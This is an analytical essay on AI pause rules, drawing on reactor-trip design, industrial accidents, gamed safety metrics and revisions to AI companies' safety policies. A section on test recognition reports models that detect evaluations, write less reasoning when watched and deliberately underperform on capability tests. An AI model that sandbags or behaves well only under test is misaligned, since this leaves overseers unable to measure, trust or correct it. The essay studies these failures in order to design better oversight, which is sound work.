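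But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed ceiling on computing power soon allows more capable models than its designers intended. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to lower the ceiling as this happens, guided by capability tests with a substantial safety margin, but relying on those tests brings back the measurement problem. Self-accelerating research is the worst case for such a rule, because much of its output would be better methods. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so a trigger based on computing power alone would have missed it.

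A better reply is that no single measure has to be accurate if several agree. The trip that protected Kewaunee's fuel combined five readings. An AI rule could combine the time horizon, the capabilities index, the share of work that AI leads and the success rate on real tasks, and require a pause when, say, three of the four passed their limits. Each measure has serious faults, but most of them would be wrong in the same direction at once only by coincidence.

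That holds only if the measures' errors are independent. The time horizon and the capabilities index would both overstate progress if models improved mainly on checkable tasks, and understate it if testers failed to draw out the models' abilities. The two measures could then agree and both be wrong, like gauges connected to the same blocked pipe. The success rate on real work is a more independent check, and so far it shows change in the same direction as the others but of a different size.

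Developers could test a combination of readings by publishing them with a forecast of how capable the next model will be and when it will be ready. Over a year or two, they could see whether the combined readings predict both better than the best single reading does. Two independent teams could also apply the same rule to the same confidential data without consulting each other. The rule isn't ready if the teams disagree on whether to call a pause.

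Neither exercise provides a known value to calibrate against, but an experiment might. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A company could take the agents away from a few randomly chosen teams and compare their progress with that of similar teams that kept them. This would give it a direct estimate of how much AI speeds up their research, which it could use to check the other measures. The experiment would be expensive, and the difference might be hard to detect with so few teams. It would also miss effects that appear only when a whole company changes how it works. But if a company's staff really value the agents as highly as OpenAI's researchers said they did, it should see a difference within three months.

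## How many false alarms a stopping rule can bear

A pause rule that relies on rough measurements of AI research will sometimes stop work unnecessarily. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much is lost in a needless pause and on whether the measurements tend to be wrong at the same time. The nuclear industry has the most useful experience, because American plants have counted their unplanned reactor trips for decades.

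### What a needless trip costs

A reactor that trips for no reason stops selling electricity. A 1,000-megawatt plant produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth about $1 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally on a trade website, shows that reactors took an average of about 11 days to return to full power over the past five years. Eleven days of lost output would cost roughly $10 million. A spurious trip probably costs less, because the average includes reactors that tripped when something broke and needed repairs.

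The shutdown also strains the plant. Power falls to a few per cent within seconds, metal parts cool and contract, and pumps and valves that normally stand idle have to work. Designers allow for a limited number of these cycles, typically several hundred over a plant's life. If one of the idle pumps fails to start, a false alarm can become a real emergency. Risk analysts therefore count an unplanned trip as an *initiating event*, a possible first step towards an accident, even if the alarm was false.

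False trips also reduce operators' trust in the alarm. Suppose a reactor needs to trip once in ten years but trips falsely three times a year. Thirty of the 31 trips in a decade are then false, and an operator who assumes the next one is false will nearly always be right. This does little harm when the trip is automatic, since the control rods drop whatever the operator believes. It matters more when a person has to act on the alarm. Hospital staff hear so many false alarms from bedside monitors that they become slower to respond, and an engineer whose last ten alerts were false may look for an innocent explanation of the eleventh before stopping a training run. After enough false alarms, people start to bypass the safeguard.

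### Forty years of reactor trips

The nuclear industry counts unplanned trips per 7,000 hours of critical operation, meaning hours in which the chain reaction sustains itself. A typical plant runs for about that long in a year. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's report *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), the median plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic trips in 1980 and none in 2000.

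The totals below include trips that operators started by hand. The rates are rough conversions based on the number of American reactors in each year and the share of the year they ran.

| Year | Unplanned trips in the United States | Approximate rate per 7,000 critical hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 285 | 3 |
| 1998 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 2010 | 77 | 0.6 |
| 2019 | 48 | 0.4 |
| 2022 | at most 41 | 0.4 |

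The 2022 figure comes from *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, a study for the NRC by Johnson and Ma (2023). It is a maximum because they count some trips under more than one heading. The only source for later years is NukeWorker's unofficial tally, which lists more than 770 trips since 2011, or about 50 a year. Operators tripped the reactor manually in about two in five cases.

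These counts cover all unplanned trips, many of which were justified. Johnson and Ma put 34 of the 41 events in 2022 in a class for causes that did not directly affect the plant's ability to remove heat. That class includes spurious trips, turbine failures and deliberate shutdowns by operators, so the number of false alarms is unclear.

Most of the improvement came before 2000. NEI attributes it partly to better equipment management. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to raise its own standards, pressed plants to find single components whose failure could trip the reactor. The NRC's maintenance rule made operators monitor the equipment that matters most for safety. The NRC also credits the inspectors it stations at every plant, the publication of performance data and more attention to human error.

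Since 2000, the NRC has carried out extra inspections at plants with more than three trips per 7,000 hours. It used performance in 1997 and 1998 to set such thresholds at levels that about 95% of plants would meet. Manual trips count too, so an operator who shuts down the reactor on a mistaken suspicion worsens the plant's record. Penalising false alarms may also discourage justified shutdowns, and an AI rule that scored companies on needless pauses would have the same weakness.

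Some evidence suggests that plants did not reduce their trips by making the trip system less sensitive, which would have left them less safe. NEI ran the NRC's risk models for six types of reactor, first with failure data from before the reforms and then with current data. The estimated frequency of core damage fell by a factor of 4.3 on average, partly because initiating events had become three times rarer. The NRC also takes the fall in automatic trips as a sign of far fewer safety problems. NEI is a trade association, and both it and the regulator have reasons to praise the industry, while accidents are too rare for a few decades without one to prove much. But operators can make false alarms rarer without changing the threshold, for example by replacing a faulty valve that keeps tripping the reactor.

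### Voting between channels

Operators can also reduce false trips by installing several channels and tripping the reactor only when more than one reports danger. Suppose that on each check, a channel has a 1% chance of missing a danger when one is present and a 1% chance of reporting one when none is, and that the channels err independently.

Under a one-out-of-two rule, the reactor trips if either of two channels signals a trip. A trip is missed only if both channels fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. However, either channel alone can cause a false trip, so the probability of one is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. Compared with a single channel, the rule makes missed trips 100 times rarer and false trips about twice as common.

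Under a two-out-of-three rule, one faulty channel can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. Both kinds of mistake need at least two channels to be wrong. There are three possible pairs, plus the small chance that all three are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With two out of four, a missed trip requires three channels to fail, since any two that work will stop the reactor. A false trip still takes only two, and four channels contain six possible pairs:

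missed trip: 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

false trip: 6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006

A two-out-of-four system is twice as likely as a two-out-of-three system to trip falsely, but about 75 times less likely to miss a necessary trip. That is a good trade for a reactor, where a missed trip could be a disaster. The fourth channel also lets technicians take one channel out of service for testing and still have a two-out-of-three system.

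### Failures that channels share

Real channels don't always fail independently. One technician may miscalibrate all four with the same faulty test equipment, or all four may contain the same design error. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures affect every channel at once. The chance of such a failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and no voting rule can correct it, because all four channels are wrong at once.

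| Rule | Missed, independent failures | False, independent failures | Missed, a tenth shared | False, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0011 | 0.019 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| Two out of four | 0.000004 | 0.0006 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |

With shared failures, a two-out-of-four system misses about one danger in 1,000, compared with four in a million without them. Adding three channels to a single one then makes missed trips only ten times rarer, instead of 2,500 times. Going from three channels to four, which looked so valuable before, now removes only about a fifth of missed trips.

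A fifth or sixth channel of the same type would barely help. Engineers gain more by making the channels different, for instance by measuring another variable, buying instruments from another manufacturer or having another team calibrate them. But the channels can still fail from a common cause that nobody thought of, as happened at one American plant.

### Two high readings at Fort Calhoun

Fort Calhoun, a reactor in Nebraska, measured its power with four channels. Six times between June 2001 and February 2002, two of the channels falsely showed a rise in power. Omaha Public Power District, which ran the plant, explains the cause in its *Fort Calhoun Station Unit No. 1 License Amendment Request* (2002). The company had seen the effect only once before, in 1989, though several similar plants had also had it.

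Each channel estimated power in two ways, from the neutron flux and from how much the coolant heated up in the core, and used the higher estimate. The coolant doesn't mix completely as it leaves the core through a wide pipe, so hotter water from the middle of the core tends to flow along the top of the pipe and cooler water from the edge along the bottom. When this pattern shifted, the temperature readings in two channels rose, although the reactor was producing no more heat.

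Reactors of this type, built by Combustion Engineering, normally trip when two of four channels pass the trip limit. The plant had the same two-out-of-four rule for starting its emergency equipment, according to Omaha Public Power District's *Revised Application for Amendment of Operating License* (2000). Two channels that read too high could therefore stop the reactor. A single stream of hot water affected both channels six times in less than nine months, whereas independent errors would rarely have coincided.

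In March 2002 the company asked the NRC for permission to raise the setpoint from 107% to 109% of rated power, in time for the restart after that spring's refuelling. The analytical limit stayed at 112%, where it had been since the plant opened in 1973.

| Percentage of rated power | Original design | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical limit | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| Instrument uncertainty | 5.5 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
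| Setpoint | 106.5 | 107 | 109 |
| Margin left over | 0 | 2.68 | 0.68 |

The leftover margin of 2.68 points covered the difference that can arise between measured and real power in a rapid accident. The company had used this one allowance for every kind of accident, but newer computer models calculated the difference separately for each, so the safety analysis already included it. Keeping the whole allowance in the setpoint as well would have counted the same error twice. The company used two of the points and kept 0.68.

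The NRC agreed, and its *Fort Calhoun Station, Unit 1, License Amendment 210* (2002) became public on 6 June, ten weeks after the request. The plant's amended operating limits, in the NRC's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, give a setpoint of 109% and still use 112% for the safety analysis.

There is a good case that this was sound recalibration. The company did not change the limit that protects the fuel, and it could explain exactly where the two points came from. The NRC had added the new models to the plant's approved methods three weeks before the request. The change also made a false reading less likely to cause an unnecessary shutdown.

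A sceptic could call the change an erosion of margin. The company looked for spare margin because the trip had become a nuisance, and it used about three quarters of what it found. The setpoint has only moved up, from 106.5 to 107 and then 109. The change also did nothing about the water in the pipe, so the two channels would keep misreading and the plant would merely tolerate larger misreadings.

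The first view seems closer to the truth, but the sceptic is right that a margin also protects against errors nobody has listed. Omaha Public Power District included eight sources of error in its uncertainty of 2.32%, such as drift and the accuracy of the test equipment, but not the uneven water temperature. That error happened to push the readings up, which is the safe direction. If the next unlisted error pushes them down, only 0.68 percentage points of margin remain to absorb it.

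Canadian engineers have argued over a similar change, with less agreement about the method. As a reactor's cooling system ages, it removes heat less well, and the operator may have to run at lower power to keep enough distance from the trip setpoint. *Variable ROP Setpoints Remove Random Epistemic Detector Error* (Laratta, 2013) describes a debate about using a new statistical method to raise the setpoints instead. Laratta complained that the new method's supporters had not shown which part of the old one was wrong, and that the old method's defenders had not justified it. He proposed letting the setpoints adjust continuously to the detectors' readings, which would remove an error that fixed setpoints have to allow for. Outsiders could trace Fort Calhoun's new setpoint to a particular allowance, but Laratta thought the Canadian debate lacked that kind of explanation. Without it, an outsider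 cannot tell whether a higher setpoint corrects an error or only suits the operator.

### Independent channels for an AI rule

A pause rule that combines four measures of AI research would work the same way. Suppose each measure has a 20% chance of being wrong in either direction at a quarterly review. This rate is invented, but it is not obviously too high for today's measures. If any two of the four can trigger a pause, the rule misses a real acceleration in 2.7% of reviews but gives a false alarm in 18%. Over four reviews, the chance of at least one needless pause is about 55%.

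If three of the four must agree, the two error rates swap. False alarms fall to 2.7% of reviews, or about a 10% chance per year, but the rule misses a real acceleration 18% of the time. Reactor designers prefer the version that rarely misses, but a developer that had to stop for months after each alarm would probably insist on the one with fewer false alarms.

Now suppose that half of each measure's errors affect all four measures at once. Under the three-out-of-four rule, false alarms rise from 2.7% to about 10% of reviews, and the chance of a needless pause within a year rises from 10% to 36%. The share of accelerations missed hardly changes, at 16%. Whether the measures err independently therefore matters at least as much as how many there are.

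Outside evaluators are the most obvious extra channel, but two teams that receive the same test scores from the same company may repeat the same mistake. They would be more independent if each chose its own tasks and ran the model itself. Even then, both could underestimate a model that needs tools only its developer has to perform at its best. Similarly, scores on several benchmarks would all be too high if the answers had leaked into the training data, and all too low if the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly.

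Records of computing power do not rely on capability tests, and a regulator could check them against electricity bills and chip deliveries. They miss gains from better algorithms, and they may show a jump only because a product became popular. But these errors are unlikely to coincide with those of the capability tests, since a leaked benchmark can inflate test scores without changing an electricity bill. One compute record may therefore add more to the vote than a third or fourth benchmark.

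The false alarm rate also depends on how designers combine the readings. Each Fort Calhoun channel used the higher of its two power estimates, which is a one-out-of-two rule inside the channel. This protects against a flux detector that reads low, but it lets every false rise in temperature through. An AI company that reported the highest of several estimates as its official figure would be similarly protected against low estimates, but should expect more false alarms.

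### What a mistaken pause would cost

The most direct cost of a false alarm is idle equipment. If a company rents 100,000 AI chips at $2 to $3 an hour each, leaving them unused for two weeks costs between $67 million and $101 million. It can recover some of this by using the chips to serve customers or run safety tests. It must also keep paying its staff, and competitors may catch up if the pause applies to only one company. A false alarm that stopped all the leading American companies at once would not change their ranking, but companies in countries without the rule would still gain on them.

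If OpenAI's researchers were right to value their AI agents at about 30% of their team's computing power, a narrower pause that only banned agents from research would do far less damage than a complete stop. It would also target the part of the work that could accelerate itself.

Opponents of a pause usually have a much larger harm in mind, the delay to everything AI might achieve. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He gave no figure, but suppose AI would eventually prevent one in 20 of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. If a two-week pause delayed that whole benefit by two weeks, about 115,000 more people would die.

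The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that two weeks without training delay every benefit by two weeks. A new drug spends years in clinical trials, which a pause in training doesn't slow, and people can keep using the models they already have. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, made the second point in its open letter of March 2023. The letter called for a pause of at least six months and argued that society could meanwhile enjoy a "long AI summer" with existing systems. It also contains no estimate of the losses from a pause, and its argument is weaker for a long pause, which would delay the benefits of better models.

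*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, estimates how long a delay in technological progress would be worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction. Bostrom argued that delay loses an enormous number of potential lives if one counts everyone who might live in a future civilisation that spreads through space, but that extinction would lose all of them. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. On that view, a six-month false alarm does almost no harm compared with a missed trip. Delay matters much more to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because some of them will die waiting for a cure.

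These estimates differ too much to average, but a designer can still ask how many false alarms are worth accepting. If a missed trip is 100 times as harmful as a needless pause, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger exceeds about 1%. The rule could then trigger 99 needless pauses for every justified one and still break even. No company or government would put up with that, so the practical limit is people's patience, which will probably run out long before the pauses do more harm than good.

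People's tolerance for false alarms depends on how long each stop lasts as well as how many there are. American reactors tripped two or three times a year each in the late 1980s, and the industry stayed in business while it worked on the causes. Stock exchanges survived some 1,300 trading halts in individual shares on one day in August 2015 because each lasted only minutes. OpenAI's two-week pause suggests that AI companies could accept a short false alarm about once a year. A rule that stops work for months would have to be wrong much less often, perhaps once a decade, and no one can guarantee that with the present measures.

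Both sides would also have to agree on which pauses were false. After a reactor trips, engineers can check other instruments to establish whether the power really rose. The WHO's 2009 influenza declaration met its formal definition, but many people remembered it as a false alarm because the disease was mild. If a company pauses, corrects a fault and resumes without an accident, its critics can say there would have been no accident anyway, and its safety staff can say the pause prevented one. A rule could reduce such disputes by requiring the company to record, before it resumes, which reading caused the pause and whether a second team could reproduce that reading.

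## Disabled trips, gamed measurements and rewritten thresholds

People defeat stopping rules by switching off the protection, distorting the measurement, or changing the rule. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, a household may take out the battery, tape a plastic bag over the sensor, or drop its agreement never to cook without a working alarm. A remedy for one of these may do nothing about the others. For example, a lock on the battery compartment doesn't keep anyone from covering the sensor.

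### The protections at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a power surge destroyed the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine while staff were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken several rules and disabled the reactor's protections. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found this account plausible and repeated it in its report, INSAG-1. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the report concluded that only flagrant violations could have turned the design's faults into a disaster.

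Six years later, after two Soviet commissions had reinvestigated the accident, the group revised its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. It concluded that several of the actions previously described as violations had not broken any rule.

| Action | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off the emergency core cooling | Against the rules | Permitted, with the chief engineer's approval; probably no effect on the accident |
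| Blocking the trip for the loss of both turbines | Against the rules; the trip would have saved the reactor | Required at low power; the trip might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
| Disabling the trip on low water in the steam drums | Against the rules | Did not happen; the trip still worked, at a lower water level |
| Running below 700 megawatts of heat | Against the rules | Permitted, though it should not have been |
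| Withdrawing too many control rods | Against the rules | Against the rules, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

Staff could disable some protections by wiring accessible terminals together, and the plant's procedures sometimes allowed this. The emergency cooling stayed off for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power, which the test plan did not include. INSAG took this as a sign that the staff treated protections lightly.

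A ban on unauthorised bypasses would therefore have changed little. The most dangerous violation concerned a limit that no automatic system enforced. The operators had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but the computer that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes and became unreliable during the test. INSAG thought the operators probably did not know the value at the critical time. They also believed that the limit only helped them spread the power evenly, but the reactor became less stable as they withdrew rods. A pause trigger could have the same weakness if a company checked it every few months and its engineers did not know what it was for.

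### A shutdown that first raised the power

Steam absorbed far fewer neutrons than the reactor's cooling water did, so extra boiling strengthened the chain reaction, which caused more boiling. Other effects normally outweighed this feedback, but not after the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods.

The rods also had a fault. Most had graphite attached below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the operators started an emergency shutdown, the graphite moved down and pushed this water out, so the chain reaction at the bottom of the core grew stronger before the absorbing part arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

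INSAG judged that the faulty control rods were probably decisive, although nobody may ever know for certain what started the power surge. The fault also explains why INSAG changed its mind about the blocked turbine trip, which would have inserted the same rods.

Engineers had discovered the fault in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and promised to correct it, but made no changes, and nobody imposed the limits he had recommended on withdrawing rods. Apparently, many people believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur.

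Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disputed even the revised account. In a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected the idea that the high coolant flow had made the water boil at the very bottom of the core. He had gone to prison over the accident and had an obvious interest in blaming the designers, but by then INSAG had moved a long way towards his view. It still criticised the staff for changing the test on the spot by going ahead at 200 megawatts when they could not reach the planned 700.

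### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania tripped as designed, seconds after its main supply of feedwater failed. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. A light in the control room went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that it had closed.

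Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later. A gauge showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The level was rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank, but the operators concluded that the system held too much water. Their training had warned them never to let the tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency flow, and about half the core melted.

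These operators overrode a working protection because they trusted a reading they had misunderstood, not because they wanted to evade a rule. In April 1979 the NRC told operators of similar reactors that they could still override the protection, but only under conditions set in advance. In most cases, they could turn the pumps down only after the pumps had run for at least 20 minutes and the coolant was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point.

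### Bhopal and Buncefield

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The liquid reacted with the water and boiled off as a gas that killed at least 3,800 people, and probably many more.

Several safeguards were out of service. Managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration in June, so the liquid was usually warmer than the alarm's set temperature, and the alarm could no longer warn of a dangerous rise. A scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was on standby. Workers had removed a section of pipe leading to the flare tower, which was meant to burn off any gas that got past the scrubber. The scrubber and the flare were probably too small for a release of this size, but refrigeration would have slowed the reaction. Union Carbide, which controlled the plant, blames a saboteur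 for the water entering the tank. Even if that is true, it does not explain why so many safeguards were off at once.

Each outage may have looked tolerable by itself because the other safeguards were supposed to provide protection. A plant needs a limit on how many safeguards can be out of service at once, as well as rules for each one.

A safety device can be disabled by accident, as happened at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank was filling when its level gauge stuck at about two-thirds full. An independent switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was full, but it had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. Staff did not know this and had left the padlock off. The tank overflowed, and the resulting explosion injured 43 people. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed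 it without logging a fault, and nobody found the cause.

### Controls on bypasses

A plant cannot prohibit every bypass. Some reactors have a startup trip at 25% power, which operators have to block to reach full power. The system allows the block only above about 10% power and restores the trip automatically if power falls below that level again, so operators don't have to remember to restore it. This method works well where an instrument can detect that the reason for the bypass has ended.

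When one of four channels fails, many American plants have 72 hours to repair it or set it to signal a trip continuously. The faulty channel then supplies one of the two votes needed for a shutdown, and any of the other three can supply the second. A spurious trip is therefore more likely until the channel is repaired, which gives the operator a reason to repair it. The original limit at many plants was one hour. The NRC extended it to six hours and later to 72, partly because hurried repairs can cause mistakes.

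Logs and indicators are less dependable. At Three Mile Island, two valves on the backup feedwater supply had been closed since maintenance two days earlier. Control room lights showed this, but a maintenance tag covered one of them, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. A log also depends on the honesty of the people who keep it. In 1999, three control rods slipped out of a reactor at Shika in Japan during maintenance, and a chain reaction started. The automatic shutdown system did not push the rods back because staff had closed the valves it relied on, and the reaction continued for about 15 minutes. The company left the event out of its records and concealed it until 2007.

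After Chernobyl, the Soviet authorities told INSAG that they had prohibited bypassing the emergency protection while a reactor was at power, and had introduced a two-key system. Two keys offer little protection if both holders answer to the same manager. Chernobyl's chief engineer, who had to approve the bypass of the emergency cooling, was part of the plant's management.

Bypassing a trip system has not led to the destruction of a power reactor since 1986. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because such accidents were always rare. False alarms also keep giving people reasons to bypass alarms. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew had silenced the general alarm so that false alarms would not wake people.

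AI companies have bypasses too. Testers switch off a model's safety filters to find out what it can do, and an engineer might exempt a training run from monitoring because alerts keep interrupting it. A company could make each exemption expire after a day, record it in a log that neither engineers nor models can edit, and require approval from someone outside the training team. Unlike a reactor, a model could also help write the software that monitors it, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

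### A count with a bonus attached

People can also defeat a rule by leaving the protection on and changing what it measures. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, paid a contractor called the Shaw Group bonuses for low injury rates at its nuclear plants. Walter Cardin, a safety manager at Shaw, kept the rate low between 2004 and 2006 by lying about how workers were hurt and how badly. Prosecutors presented evidence of more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, and some workers testified that they were denied proper treatment or waited too long for it. Shaw collected over $2.5 million in bonuses and later repaid $6.2 million. In 2013 a court sentenced Cardin to six and a half years in prison.

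The bonus was meant to make the plants safer, but it gave the person doing the counting a reason to cheat. An AI company that had to stop training after a certain number of serious incidents would have a similar reason to classify a model's break-in as a badly configured test. The Authority could have checked Shaw's reports against medical records, which Shaw did not write. An AI rule would need a similar source outside the company, such as reports from the organisations whose systems a model had entered.

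A company can also get a low reading by testing carelessly, with no intention to deceive. Anthropic's public record of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 admission that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that one round of tests had finished three days late. The company judged the risk minimal in every case. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that hurried tests were worse. That argument is reasonable, but the company was relaxing its own deadline after missing it.

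### Models that recognise tests

AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that injury counts do not have. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people. According to Rodriguez (2026), host of a podcast from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed among the limitations of its analysis that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

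A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem only if the model then behaves differently. Rodriguez reports that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests when a high score would have kept developers from releasing them. This would make a threshold based on capability tests trigger too late. A model can also inflate its score on tests of good behaviour by being careful only while it is being tested.

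Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, testers will measure a rate of 5%. If it recognises nine in ten, they will measure 1%. A company that had to pause at 3% would pause in the first case and continue in the second, although the model would be equally unreliable in real tasks. Each new model could therefore appear safer than the last just because it was better at recognising tests.

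Testers can try to correct for this by discarding runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test, but that works only if the model writes down its suspicions. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the error always goes in the same direction.

In Astra's case, the problem probably had little effect on the capability threshold, since the model's hacking results suggest that it was hardly hiding its skill. The tests of its good behaviour were more doubtful. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI also relied on monitoring what the model did, but a company that stops until its safeguards are good enough needs a trustworthy way to judge them.

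Car regulators have faced the same problem. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. European regulators have since added tests on public roads. The equivalent for AI would be to measure a random sample of a model's real work, which contains no test for the model to recognise. This would work fairly well for a pause trigger based on AI speeding up its own research, because that work happens inside the company, which can record all of it. But sampling real work might reveal a dangerous ability only when the model was already using it.

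### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company that does not want to stop can change the rule, which is simpler than cheating on a test. The best-known case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment covered deployment as well as development.

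The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and contains no such general pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations, both of which concern models that have passed its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
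- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Both conditions depend on information about rivals that Anthropic concedes it will often lack. The first may also rarely be met if Amodei is right about how close the leading companies are to one another.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models came close to them without clearly crossing them; the political climate had turned against regulation; and one company might be unable to provide the strictest protections alone. For the third, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this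 would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises. In a second post on the new policy, he complains that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

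*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not undo.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, particularly against a long pause by one company. The argument that thresholds are ambiguous is weaker, because reactor engineers treat an uncertain reading as a reason to act earlier. Anthropic did much the same in 2025, when it adopted stronger protections for one model before it was sure the model needed them. The main difficulty was that the next action might have been a long pause.

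The timing is also awkward. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic had written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had passed the threshold for AI research. It had not concluded that they had, so no pause was due yet, but it removed the general pledge when the models appeared to be nearing the threshold.

Anthropic has since reworded the research threshold twice, according to the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the public record of changes. The February version referred to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July, it added that a model would not pass the threshold if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if it would have been much slower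 without AI. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes and described the April update as mostly a clarification, but each change ruled out a reading under which a model would have passed the threshold sooner.

In the July version, Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations its specific commitments do not cover. The company paused some of its work that summer, so dropping the pledge did not rule out pausing. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy by November.

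### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 states in advance that the company may loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger for everyone, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It must first confirm that such a release has happened and judge that loosening would not add meaningfully to the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

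These conditions make the clause stricter than critics sometimes suggest, because OpenAI cannot lower its safeguards to a careless rival's level or make the change in secret. But OpenAI alone judges whether the conditions are met. The clause could also weaken the safeguards required at the Critical threshold for self-improvement.

Rodriguez cites the clause as evidence that competitive pressure has entered the companies' own rules, and concludes that someone needs to set rules for all of them. Stelling and colleagues object more broadly that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry without anyone breaking a commitment. Suppose five companies each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a sixth releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. If all five had a clause like OpenAI's, each could argue for lowering its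 rate to 65%, and the least careful company would in effect have set the standard for the rest. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but only if each company applies it honestly when it is losing customers.

### Who may change a threshold

In the older fields, the organisation that has to stop usually cannot loosen the rule by itself.

| Rule | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | What the public can do |
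|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip setpoint in a US plant's licence | The plant's operator | The NRC | Comment or ask for a hearing |
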